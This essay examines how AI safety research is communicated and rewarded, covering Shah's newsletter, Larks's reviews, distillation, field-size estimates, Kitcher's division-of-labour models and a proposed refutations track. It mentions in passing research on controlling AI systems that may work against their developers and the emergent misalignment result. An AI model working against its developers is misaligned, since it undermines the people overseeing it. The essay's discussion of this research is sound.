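A summary saves time only for people who would otherwise have read the paper. If Shah was right that the newsletter's main benefit was to widen what researchers follow, many of its readers would never have opened most of the papers it summarized. Reading the summaries took those readers time without saving them any, so the benefit has to come from what they learned.

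Readers can easily spend more time on a newsletter issue than its writers do. If 450 people each read an issue for ten minutes, that adds up to 75 hours, about four times as long as the newsletter's team took to write it. A dull issue therefore wastes much more of the field's time than the writing alone took. Shortening the summaries or putting the most important items first could save more time than writing them faster. Shah advised busy readers to read only the highlights, or to ignore the weekly email and search the spreadsheet when they came across an interesting paper.

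Averages also hide rare large gains. If once every ten issues a reader finds a method that saves 200 hours, that offsets the 20 hours spent on each issue, even if nobody else saves any time. A reader survey would probably miss this, because someone who uses a method a year later may not remember where they heard of it.

Summaries may benefit newcomers by leading them to spend more time studying. One college student told Shah that they had begun to build up knowledge by looking up whatever they didn't understand in his summaries. The summaries would score negatively for this student if judged by minutes saved. An experienced researcher who reads only a summary may save an hour but be unable to use the paper's method, because Shah left out details it requires.

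Counting the minutes saved also leaves out the value of a second opinion. Shah considered his opinions the newsletter's key feature, because authors think their own ideas are important and tend to write about them too favourably. Readers could learn how much the work mattered from someone who had not done it, although the newsletter avoided strong criticism of particular papers. This is close to what a reviewer abstract provides, with a fraction of the effort and much less scrutiny. A careless opinion could also mislead many readers at once.

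Shah could have measured more of this with a simple experiment. Each week he could have picked two papers he considered equally worth covering, tossed a coin to decide which to summarise, and checked a year later which one other researchers had used. Fifty pairs would have been too few to detect a small effect, but they might have revealed a large one. The test would have taken hardly any extra time, since he was already leaving out papers he could have covered.

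### Annual reviews

Weekly summaries help people keep up, but someone deciding which organisation to fund or join needs a wider view. A writer known as Larks published a literature review and charity comparison every year from 2016 to 2021. For each edition, Larks read much of the year's AI safety research and compared each organisation's output with its budget. The reviews were meant to help donors as GiveWell, a charity evaluator, helps people who give to global health. In the 2018 edition, Larks noted that nobody else seemed to have attempted this.

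A review for donors can pay for itself with very few readers, because each decision may involve a lot of money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten donors give $100,000 each and a review persuades them to move a tenth of it to groups that will do 50% more good with it. The improvement is worth $50,000, which would pay for 500 hours of work at $100 an hour, even if the review saves the donors no reading time.

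Larks said comparing output with budget gives a sense of average cost-effectiveness, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. Larks partly addressed this by comparing each group's reserves with its annual budget, which shows how urgently the group needs money but not what it would do with more.

Looking back, Larks described these reviews as a huge amount of somewhat painful work and said it had never been clear how many people they helped. The reviews received many votes on the forum, but so did posts that had taken much less effort. The highlight was apparently a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Larks heard about it only much later and knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result.

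*Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praises the volume of the work and goes on to discuss the state of the field, so at least one reader used the review as a starting point for new arguments. Shah covered Larks's 2019 charity comparison in his newsletter. When a reader asked him for a yearly overview, Shah suggested picking the most interesting papers from Larks's review and then looking up their summaries in Shah's spreadsheet. Larks's choices would also give that reader a view other than Shah's of what was important. Shah and Larks saved each other work, since neither had to provide both the overview and the explanations.

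The Shallow reviews took over part of this role after Larks stopped. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, states that, unlike Larks's reviews, it is not mainly meant to direct donations. It organises the field by research programme and gives rough estimates of funding and staff. Its writers asked readers for corrections, which is an easy way to improve a survey by non-specialists.

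The third edition, for 2025, drew on a search of every alignment paper on arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. Its writers wanted it to help readers look up half-remembered papers as well as get oriented in the field. An entry that takes two hours makes up for that time if it saves 12 people ten minutes each, not counting the time spent on the search.

Covering many topics leaves little time for each estimate. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of between 2 and 20 full-time people work on weak-to-strong generalisation. A narrower range would help a student choosing a subject, because another person adds much more to a group of two than to a group of twenty. The review also names researchers in the area, and a single email to one of them could narrow the range.

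Much of a survey's influence, like a critique's, doesn't show up in citations. Someone who finds a paper through a survey will usually cite the paper but not the survey.

There are also several competing surveys. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, from 2022, lists six earlier works as related overviews, including Larks's reviews, an overview by Neel Nanda and a list of organisations by 80,000 Hours. The six differ in purpose. Evan Hubinger's compares 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, while Nate Soares's is closer to a critique, arguing that various plans miss the hardest parts of the problem.

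When two surveys overlap, the later one helps only as far as it improves on the earlier one. If an existing survey saves a newcomer 45 minutes and a better one would save 60, the new survey saves only 15 more minutes for each reader who would have found the old one. It then needs four times as many readers to justify the hours spent writing it as it would if the old survey didn't exist. The writer could instead offer corrections to the existing survey, which might take an afternoon. Writing a new survey makes more sense when the old one is out of date or the new one is for a different audience.

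### Reading lists and how they age

The value of a reading list depends almost entirely on $g$, the gain from better choices. The list does little to reduce the effort of reading a paper, but it can keep a reader from choosing the wrong one. By Shah's account, selection was also the quick part of producing a digest, since he could judge in minutes whether to include something and then spent hours reading and summarising it. He planned to keep adding every relevant link to his spreadsheet after he could no longer write a summary for each.

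Choosing papers is quick only for someone who already knows the subject. Shah's five minutes relied on years of reading, and his judgement was weaker outside his own areas. He often left out good work on the mathematical foundations of agency because he found it hard to understand, and the spreadsheet covered nothing from before 2018. A newcomer could assume the missing papers were left out because they were unimportant. A sentence at the top of a list saying what it leaves out would prevent this.

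Even a well-chosen list loses value as the field moves on. Issue 172 of the newsletter is an extreme case because much of it listed jobs and contests. Shah left out those whose deadlines had passed during the gap, but three of the rest had deadlines of 13 July, 31 July and 2 August, so those entries were useless within a month of the podcast's release. Lists of who is working on what last longer, but the staff numbers in the 2022 overview, such as about four to six people for a group that had started that spring, were likely to be wrong within a year or two. Its descriptions of the groups' research problems should stay accurate for longer.

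Suppose ten newcomers a month use a reading list, and it saves each of them an hour when it is new. The list will save about 87 hours over its life if its value halves every six months, and about 346 hours if its value halves every two years. These numbers are invented, but they show that how quickly a list ages can matter as much as how well its contents were chosen. A list of textbook chapters and classic arguments could therefore save more time in total than a list of this year's best papers, even if each reader would at first prefer the newer list.

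Updating a list is often a better use of time than making a new one. After a year, the list with the six-month half-life saves only 2.5 hours a month. If a 5-hour update restores its original value, the list saves an additional 7.5 hours in the first month, so the update saves more time than it took within three weeks. The person who made the list can usually update it fastest. Many lists probably go without updates because their authors have moved on to other subjects, and a new author who wants credit would rather publish a new list.

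An old list with a recent date can be worse than no list. Readers who see that a list is from 2022 will look for something newer, but they may trust a recently dated list that its author has only partly revised. Dating each entry separately takes a few seconds and lets readers judge how current it is.

### The call for distillers

Olah and Carter asked in 2017 why almost nobody worked as a research distiller, and suggested the main reason was a lack of support. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth called for more people to take up this role. He thought many technical alignment researchers were mediocre or worse at explaining their ideas, and that even the better ones lost time explaining them. He had the rough mathematics for one of his own posts about two months before he published it. Explaining it caused the delay, and he still didn't think the explanation was especially good.

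Wentworth described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller chooses existing research and explains it, as Rob Miles does in videos about AI safety. An adjunct distiller works with a researcher or a team and writes up their ideas, as Mark Xu had done with Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. The skills for this work include inventing intuitive examples and finding the simple story behind a mathematical argument.

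Whether an adjunct saves time depends on how scarce these skills are. Suppose a researcher needs 80 hours to write a good explanation, and a distiller needs 100 hours plus 20 hours of the researcher's time to answer questions. Using the distiller frees 60 of the researcher's hours but takes 100 of the distiller's. This is worthwhile if an hour of the researcher's time is worth at least 1.7 times an hour of the distiller's.

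If distillation takes as much creativity and understanding as research, as Olah and Carter believe, anyone who can do it well could also do good research. Their time would then be worth nearly as much as the researcher's, so the researcher should write the explanation. Wentworth's proposal works best if some people are much better at explaining ideas than at producing them. One reader of his post thought many people who wanted to do alignment research would be more useful explaining it. Mark Xu is not a clear example, because Wentworth believed Xu distilled other people's work to prepare for doing technical research later.

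Another reader objected to treating explanation and original research as separate activities. Someone who explains a result may find a mistake in it, which is original research, and researchers also spend much of their time trying to become less confused. This reader had spent months on explanatory writing and suspected that they had learned more from it than anyone would from reading it. Such a project can be worthwhile as training even if nobody reads it, and the time spent on publishing should include only the extra work of making it fit for others.

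The call had some effect. Around the time of Wentworth's post, a small group began planning a course, and five months later it published *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*. The six-week programme was to start in mid-September 2022, to coincide with a distillation competition. The organisers planned for 9 to 20 participants, in three to five groups of three or four. Participants would spend two weeks studying what makes a distillation useful, three weeks mainly writing one, and a final week reviewing how it went. One applicant thought this was too much theory at the start and suggested writing something short in the first week and improving it after feedback.

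A LessWrong reader who later looked back on this wave of distillation projects found some of the results great but many mediocre, and had begun to flinch at posts with "distillation" in the title. The reader considered writing an explanation a sensible way to learn, but thought most people who do it are not yet skilled and that their posts made the good explanations harder to find. The reader also pointed out that Wentworth had asked for people who would develop the skill, whereas contests and courses mostly produced one-off pieces. This is one person's impression rather than a count of good and bad entries, but it fits what *Distill*'s editors learned about the effort a good explanation takes.

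Weak explanations can use up much of the time that good ones save. Suppose one explanation in ten is good, readers can't tell in advance which, and they give up on a weak one after ten minutes. The average reader will go through nine weak ones first and lose 90 minutes. If the good one saves two hours, the net gain is half an hour. If only one in twenty is good, the average reader loses 190 minutes and would have done better to struggle through the original paper.

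One suggestion on LessWrong was for writers to test an explanation by sitting beside someone from the intended audience and asking them to think aloud as they read a draft. Two such sessions might take only three hours and would show where readers get stuck, which the author usually can't see. Contest organisers can also give every entrant feedback but publish only the best few explanations. Entrants still get most of the training value, and readers don't have to sort through the other entries.

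## How the size of the field changes the comparison

A good explanation is worth more in a field of 1,000 people than in one of 100, because more people can use it. The value of a critique and the difficulty of arranging a peer review also depend on the field's size, but they don't simply rise with it.

### How many researchers there are

After Shah's rough guess in 2019, Stephen McAleese made more careful estimates by listing organisations and adding up their staff, counting two half-time workers as one person. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted authors instead, using keywords and a language model to find safety and ethics papers at 12 conferences.

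| Period | Number | Who it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100–200 | Technical and strategy researchers (Shah) |
| 2022 | About 400 | 300 people in technical work, 100 in other work such as policy (McAleese) |
| 2025 | About 1,100 | 600 in technical work, 500 in other work (McAleese) |
| 2020–2025 | 9,634 | Authors whose papers matched safety keywords but no ethics keywords (Roytburg and Miller) |

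Only 1,233 of the 9,634 authors had written two or more of these papers. Many of the rest probably work mainly on something else.

McAleese's figure counts the people at organisations known for AI safety. A researcher at CHAI told him that it missed many academics and Chinese groups, and that CHAI had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 he listed. He also overcounted by listing Apart Research twice. The companies are the hardest to count. McAleese gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic 85 technical safety staff between them. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* puts more than 500 people "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone, which means improving a model's behaviour through further training. Most of them work on the teams that prepare models for release, and whether they count as safety researchers depends on the definition.

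The newest figures are for papers rather than people. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, the number of accepted safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026. These totals depend on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the recent growth seems to be outside the organisations on McAleese's list. By one estimate from spring 2026, another 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish safety research fellowships that year, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field.

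A reasonable low estimate is that six hundred people do technical safety research as their main job. Several thousand others contribute occasionally.

### More readers and more to read

Suppose a summary takes three hours to write and saves each interested reader ten minutes. It takes 18 such readers to save as much time as the summary took to write. The number of people interested in that particular paper may not change as the field grows.

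If a field doubles because more people join its existing specialities, each summary has twice as many readers. If the new people open new specialities instead, each paper has the same audience as before, and there are twice as many papers to summarise. A speciality of 15 people would then remain too small to justify the three hours, however large the whole field became.

As the field grows, a digest that tries to cover everything has to get longer or leave out more. Shah already expected to fall behind in 2019, especially since the Alignment Forum had opened, so he planned to list some papers without summaries.

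Growth makes introductions to the whole field more useful than it makes specialist writing, because every newcomer can use an introduction. If a guide takes 40 hours to write and saves each newcomer half an hour, it saves 50 hours in total if 100 people arrive in a year, and 1,000 hours if 2,000 do. Someone who likes explaining things should probably write for newcomers when the field is growing quickly, and for specialists only when the speciality is large.

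### More at stake and more possible critics

When more people build on a claim, a critique of it can redirect more work. But each of those people might also write the critique. If $n$ other researchers work on the target, and each has a chance $r$ of publishing the same critique in time, the counterfactual value of writing it is proportional to

$$n(1-r)^n.$$

The value of a critique is the amount of work at stake multiplied by the chance that nobody else writes the critique. If $n$ researchers work on the target and each has a chance $r$ of writing the critique, the value is highest when $n$ is about $1/r$. For example, if each researcher has a 5% chance of writing it, the best target has about 20 people working on it, and critiquing a target with 80 people is worth less than critiquing one with 5.

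The calculation changes if people rely on one another to do the checking. In a larger group, each person may be less inclined to check because they assume someone else will. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which $r$ falls to $1/n$ and the expected number of other critics stays at one. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Other researchers on the target | Chance that nobody else writes it, if $r$ is 5% | Relative value, if $r$ is 5% | Relative value, if $r$ is $1/n$ |
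|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 60% | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 36% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 40 | 13% | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| 80 | 2% | 1.3 | 29.2 |

The two columns support opposite conclusions about whether to pick popular targets. Toby Ord's argument about reinforcement learning, which many people discussed and nobody had audited, looks more like the last column. An obvious flaw in a famous paper may be closer to the fixed 5%, since many readers will easily notice it. A critic who can't tell which case applies should ask around before starting. Asking is easier in a small speciality, where one email can reach everyone who might be working on the same thing.

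### Finding a reviewer

The average amount of reviewing per person doesn't depend on the size of the field:

$$\frac{\text{reviews}}{\text{person}} = \frac{\text{reviews}}{\text{paper}} \times \frac{\text{papers}}{\text{person}}.$$

If each paper needs 2.5 reviews and the field publishes one paper a year for every two researchers, the average researcher writes 1.25 reviews a year. At 12 hours per review, that takes 15 hours. The average is the same for 600 researchers publishing 300 papers as for 6,000 publishing 3,000.

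The field's growth rate does matter, because newcomers often publish before they can review well. Suppose they need three years to learn. If the field grows by 21% a year, the rate McAleese estimated for technical staff, and nobody leaves, 56% of researchers have enough experience to review well. Each of them has to write about 1.8 times the average number of reviews per researcher. At 50% growth, each has to write about 3.4 times the average. The number of papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the load on experienced reviewers may be rising faster than an estimate based on staff growth would show.

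A larger field does make it easier to find suitable reviewers for a particular paper. With 600 researchers spread evenly over 40 specialities, each speciality would have 15. If three of them write a paper and five others are their colleagues or recent co-authors, seven possible reviewers remain. If each has a one in three chance of agreeing, an editor who asks all seven has a 43% chance of getting at least three reviews.

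If the field doubles to 1,200 without adding specialities, each speciality has 30 people. The same exclusions leave 22 possible reviewers, and the chance of getting three is 99%. If the field doubles by adding 40 specialities, each editor again has seven possible reviewers. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate one possible reason the Alignment Journal, which covers a wide range of theoretical subjects, had so many reviewer places to fill.

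Real specialities vary in size. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people work on unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge or abilities from a trained model. It estimates 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability, the approach that Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted. If eight people were excluded, an editor would have 2 to 42 possible reviewers for a paper on unlearning and 22 to 52 for one on pragmatic interpretability.

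An editor who runs out of reviewers can look in a neighbouring field, but that may be hard. Roytburg and Miller found that, among authors with at least two papers, 73.5% of the collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher. They also found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. An editor who knows the people who wrote those papers can reach many more reviewers, but those people probably get a lot of requests. The fields may be less separate than these figures suggest, though, because 51% of authors with at least two papers matched keywords from both.

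### Models of divided labour

The value of any one person's work depends on how everyone else is divided between approaches. Philosophers of science have studied this as the division of cognitive labour. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who all want to find the structure of an important molecule and agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models. Each chemist therefore uses X-rays, nobody tries the models, and the structure has still not been found.

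Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better to keep a few people on the less promising method. In Kitcher's simplest version, $n$ people working on a method with promise $p$ have a chance of success of

$$p\,(1 - e^{-kn}).$$

The promise $p$ is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort, and $k$ measures how quickly it responds to more people. With $N$ researchers and two methods that can't both succeed, the total chance of success is highest when the number on the better method is

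$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}.$$

At this point, one more person would help either method equally. Splitting the group is worthwhile if $\ln p_1 - \ln p_2$ is less than $kN$. This is more likely when there are many researchers, when effort produces results quickly, or when the methods are similarly promising.

The larger the group, the more it loses when everyone uses the better method. Suppose that method has a promise of 0.6, the other has 0.3, and $k$ is 0.1. A group of six or fewer does best if everyone uses the better method. A group of 15 does best with 11 people on it and 4 on the other, which gives a 49.9% chance of success, compared with 46.6% if everyone uses the better method. For a group of 40, a split of about 23 to 17 raises the chance from 58.9% to 78.5%.

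Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. Suppose each of two methods needs 30 people to reach its full promise. A group of 15 would have a 30% chance of success if everyone joined the better method, but only about 15% if it split 8 to 7. A small field may therefore be right to concentrate on one method, even though it then has no alternative if that method fails. A group of 60 or more could staff both methods fully.

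The relevant $N$ is the number of people working on one problem, so for AI safety it is closer to 15 or 40 than to 600. Nobody has measured $k$ for a safety research programme. The model also requires everyone to recognise a correct answer when it appears. Chemists can test a proposed structure, but safety researchers may be unable to test in advance whether a training method will keep a much more capable system honest.

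Critics would have nothing to do in Kitcher's model, because everyone in it can tell when an answer is wrong. But the model can still show what a group loses when members become critics. If two people leave the group of 15 to check results, and the rest split in the best way, the chance of success falls by 4.2 percentage points. If two people leave the group of 40, it falls by only 1.2 points. The drop is smaller because each extra technical worker adds less in a large group. The benefit of a check doesn't fall in the same way, since more people can use the result.

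### Rewards for being first

Researchers might spread out without anyone directing them if science gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and none to close rivals. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the purpose of this priority rule is to divide effort among research programmes in the way that most benefits society.

The formula above shows how this could work if everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be first. If all 40 researchers use the better method, each has about a 1.5% chance of the credit. Someone who switches to the unused method has almost twice that chance, so people move until about 30 use the better method and 10 use the other. The group's chance of success is then 76.0%, close to the best possible 78.5%. In a group of 15, each person has a 3.1% chance of the credit on the better method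 and would have 2.9% alone on the other, so nobody moves, although the group would be more likely to succeed if four people did. Competition for credit may therefore do less to spread people across methods in a small speciality.

Felipe Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* that this defence of the priority rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. A second team that repeats a discovery adds little if the first result was certainly right. If many first results are wrong, the second team may be doing the more useful work, but the rule gives it little reason to start. This is a serious problem for AI safety, where the emergent misalignment result turned out to depend heavily on which model was tested.

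The size of a field limits how it can staff replications. In a field of 600 researchers with 40 specialities, one full-time replicator per speciality would take up 6.7% of the researchers. A central team of 12 would take up only 2%, but each member would have to cover three or four specialities and would spend more time learning unfamiliar methods. For a small field, it may be cheaper to pay people who already use a method to repeat the result they are about to build on.

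Credit also depends on who hears about a discovery. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) argues that the way news spreads through a scientific community undermines the favourable account of the priority rule and can put some researchers at a disadvantage. If two people have the same idea and only one is well known on the Alignment Forum, the other may get no credit even if they had it first. The incentive to try an unpopular method is then weakest for people outside the main groups, who might be the most likely to think of one.

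Another difficulty is that researchers seldom know how promising a method is before they try it. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised the models of Kitcher and Strevens, and Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative. In this model, possible research approaches are points on a landscape, and the height of each point is the value of that approach. Scientists don't know the landscape at first and learn its shape by exploring. This seems a better description of AI safety, where experts disagree about which approaches could work at all. It also gives critics a clearer purpose, since a published failure saves others from exploring the same ground.

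Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good distribution of research effort depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on something like an invisible hand. No one in AI safety has the power of Kitcher's imagined "philosopher-monarch", who could assign every scientist to a task, but the field does have a dominant donor. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three conferences from 2019 to 2026, 120 acknowledge Coefficient Giving and only 10 acknowledge the next most common philanthropic funder. Most papers acknowledge neither, so the donor's influence is greatest among the dedicated organisations.

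A large funder could pay for neglected methods or replications that nobody has a personal reason to attempt. It could also draw everyone into the same work. Transformer argues that safety research is concentrated in a few small clusters when it should cover a wider range of approaches. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers, or 28%, while research on controlling AI systems that may be working against their developers accounts for 9 papers. But these conferences may suit interpretability better, and much of the work on control appears elsewhere.

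### When everyone reads the same opinion

In 2019 nearly everyone in the field read Shah's newsletter, and he worried that it might cause an information cascade. If an opinion in it was wrong, readers might all accept it and then become far too confident in it because all their colleagues seemed to agree.

This can happen even if the writer is a better judge than the readers. Suppose 15 researchers are deciding whether a method is sound. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right 79% of the time. If they all instead adopt the opinion of a newsletter writer who is right 70% of the time, each researcher becomes more accurate, but the group's accuracy falls from 79% to 70%. With 41 researchers, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time, so the larger group loses more by deferring. This is the same conflict between individual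 and collective interests as in Kitcher's story about the molecule.

Shah thought the risk was low overall. The newsletter covered so much that some readers would always forget any given idea, so he doubted that one could spread through the whole field unless it was a large idea that he repeated often. His best example was his general opposition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's way of thinking about AI risk, but that way of thinking was still common among researchers after a year of newsletters. He would also have been surprised if established researchers adopted a whole outlook just because others held it, although he thought they might give other people's opinions too much weight.

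One reader added that the newsletter clearly marked which opinions were Shah's own, so people would know to question them. Shah wasn't fully convinced. He replied that journalism has the same feature, and people still accept what journalists write. He was mainly concerned about researchers reading outside their own areas, who would be less able to spot a mistake. The reader also pointed out that this community is unusually alert to information cascades. Shah agreed and said this was his main reason for not worrying more, but he wasn't confident that it was enough.

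Shah's first argument is fairly strong for opinions about individual papers. It is weaker for judgements about which research programmes are worth pursuing, because people repeat those in conversations and funding decisions as well as in newsletters. The Bostrom and Yudkowsky view survived a year of mild opposition, but it was already established. A new idea with few defenders might disappear much more easily.

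The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied the value of transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for a group to test its options before settling on one. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* reviews his work along with other models and finds that many of the benefits of dividing scientific work come from differences among the people doing it.

Waiting to compare results can keep a field from abandoning a good method too early. Suppose a new method is good, but any single trial of it has a 40% chance of failing. If everyone hears about the first trial and gives up when it fails, the field loses the method 40% of the time. If three groups run independent trials before comparing results, and the field keeps the method if any trial succeeds, it loses the method only 6.4% of the time. This takes two more trials and raises the chance of keeping a bad method that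 succeeds by chance.

Researchers in a small field can get some of this benefit without hiding results from one another. They can write down what they think of a paper before reading anyone else's opinion. A digest can also print two independently written opinions, as the same reader suggested to Shah. Writing a second opinion takes time, so it makes most sense for papers that could change what many people work on.

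## What colleagues reward and what they punish

Writing a critique of a colleague's paper takes time, and an unfavourable one can make an enemy. The paper's author may later referee the critic's work, sit on a hiring panel or advise a foundation. A researcher can therefore see that a critique would help the field and still have good personal reasons not to write it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month of technical work is worth 10 units to the field and earns the researcher 10 units of credit, meaning the kind of reputation that leads to jobs and grants. A month spent on a critique is worth 15 units to the field but earns only 4 units of credit. It also carries a 10% chance of offending someone whose goodwill is worth 30 units, an expected loss of 3.

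| Use of the month | Credit | Expected loss from giving offence | Net value to the researcher's career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Signed critique | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Anonymous critique | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed critique, if critique earned as much credit as technical work | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Signed critique, if nobody took offence | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Someone who thought only of their career would choose technical work over critique in every case. Giving critics full credit narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because they still risk giving offence. Anonymity removes both the risk and the credit, so it is better for a career than signing the critique only if the chance of giving offence is above about 13%. Many researchers also care about the field, which may be enough to make up a gap of 3 units but not one of 9.

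### The case for a refutations track

Machine learning researchers earn much of their credit from papers at a few large conferences. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing guidelines and the same prestige as the main track.

Their evidence that critics get too little credit is mostly anecdotal, as they acknowledge. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had apparently beaten a standard one in a comparison where the standard one was badly tuned. He said the research community would not value a paper about this, and he documented it only on Twitter. Another critic sent a study to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that explicitly invites replications, and still had to argue hard with indifferent reviewers.

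The critique in *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes, which is the closest thing to a measurement of how colleagues reward critique. This is weak evidence about credit, because most people who cite a paper are using its findings and have no reason to mention a dispute. The critique may also have taken much less work. If the original took 2,000 hours and the critique took 40, both earned the same number of citations per hour. A better test would compare how hiring committees treat people who have written each kind of paper, but nobody seems to have tried this.

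The proposal has stronger evidence that conferences honour papers with serious problems. In 2022 ICML gave an award to a paper claiming that a way of condensing training data protects privacy. Nicholas Carlini and two co-authors replied that the method was no more private than a naive alternative, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result. A year later ICML gave an award to a paper on optimisation whose main contribution, according to Francesco Orabona, was already eight years old. Orabona also co-wrote the proposal, and he and his co-authors concede that most of their anecdotes probably have another side.

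Schaeffer and colleagues argue for a separate track for critiques. Critics can already submit to the main tracks, but they say referees there often don't care about the paper being criticized or have ties to the people who wrote it. A separate track could also link each critique to its target, and could relax anonymous review when the evidence includes a public exchange with the original authors. As a precedent, they cite the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, which the conference created after deciding that researchers had too little incentive to publish such work in the main track.

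Referees would judge submissions by four criteria. A critique should be rigorous, with evidence that others can check. It should address a central claim, method or assumption rather than a minor detail or a question of who deserves credit. It should be constructive and discuss the research without attacking the researchers. It should also be significant, which depends on how influential the criticised work is and how much the critique changes people's understanding.

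The last criterion would push critics towards famous papers, even when examining a less famous dataset would be a better use of their time. It would also leave out most failed refutations. If someone spends a month trying to break a popular method and fails, the result is useful to everyone who relies on that method, but it changes few minds.

One objection to the track is that important critiques succeed without it. A 2021 paper questioned whether the methods in more than 16 prominent deep reinforcement learning papers were real improvements, and it won an award in NeurIPS's main track. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that some of the papers it questioned were six years old by then, so the field had already wasted a lot of time. An easier route to publication might make such critiques appear sooner, though no one has shown how much sooner.

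Others may worry that the track would attract petty attacks or organised campaigns against highly cited researchers, or that the refutations would themselves be wrong. The proposed safeguards are the four criteria, a right of reply, and possibly several rounds of review in which the original authors take part, all of which require careful referees. But the proposal argues that conferences can't fix ordinary peer review, because referees are unpaid, have only a few weeks and are too few for the more than 27,000 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025. A refutations track would need better reviewing from the same people. It might get that while it was small, since it's easier to find referees for a few hundred submissions than for 27,000.

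No major machine learning conference appears to have opened a track under the proposed name. NeurIPS did publish the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues in its 2025 position paper track, so the conference gave these critics some credit.

The closest development is a track for replications at NeurIPS. *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a community experiment, would become an official track at the December 2026 conference in Sydney. Authors must first get a paper accepted by TMLR, and a committee then checks that it suits the track. The organisers say replications do badly when reviewers look for novelty. They had already tried other ways of making replication worth a researcher's time, including journal publication, poster sessions at NeurIPS and a one-day conference at Princeton.

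The reproducibility track rewards a careful confirmation as much as a failure to reproduce. It suits a study like *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which tested one finding on 12 models. It has less room for conceptual critique. Carlini's complaint that InstaHide never defined privacy, for example, would have no obvious place there because it involves no experiment to repeat. Acceptance decisions were due on 7 October 2026, so it's too early to tell whether the track attracts people who would otherwise have done something else.

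### Depending on a few funders and employers

A conference can give critics more credit, but it can't stop the people they offend from hurting their careers. One offended person can do less harm when many others could offer the critic a job or a grant.

Suppose a researcher has a 60% chance of winning a grant in a given year, then publishes a critique that leads one funder to stop funding them permanently. If there is only one funder, the chance falls to zero. With two funders who are equally likely to fund the researcher and decide independently, it falls to 37%, and with five it falls to 52%. Funders who ask each other about applicants don't decide independently, so having five funders may protect a critic little better than having two.

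AI safety has one dominant donor outside the companies. Transformer reports that much of the funding for training new researchers also comes from a tight circle of donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Government science agencies have shown little interest in alignment. Employers, too, often favor people they know. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Where hiring works this way, a reputation for being difficult can hurt a critic's chances even if nobody decides to punish them.

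Colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith, but the ties at least look like conflicts of interest. They also make it personally harder to criticize a flawed paper, because the critic may see its author socially.

It's hard to tell how often funders or employers retaliate. The former OpenAI employee who described the company's review of papers asked Transformer for anonymity because he feared retaliation, but that doesn't show his fear was justified. Applicants who fail to get a grant seldom learn why, so retaliation would be hard to detect, and a rejection for other reasons could look like it. Transformer criticized the field's dependence on a few donors even though the largest of them is its own main funder. So at least some criticism of this kind is possible, though an outlet with an editor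 and a public profile may be safer than a junior researcher with a one-year grant.

### Anonymous critics

In 2023 a group calling itself Omega started a series of posts, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, about organisations that had received more than $10 million a year. The group included two technical safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience. They wanted to sign their names but believed this would be "professionally unwise".

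The first post was about Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in 2021. Omega argued that Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers, published too little, and had produced less than expected given its funding. It also reported burnout and abrupt dismissals. Redwood had tried to train a model never to describe injuries, and Omega was not surprised that the project failed, since defences against adversarial examples had been failing for almost a decade. It thought a better literature review could have saved much of the time and money.

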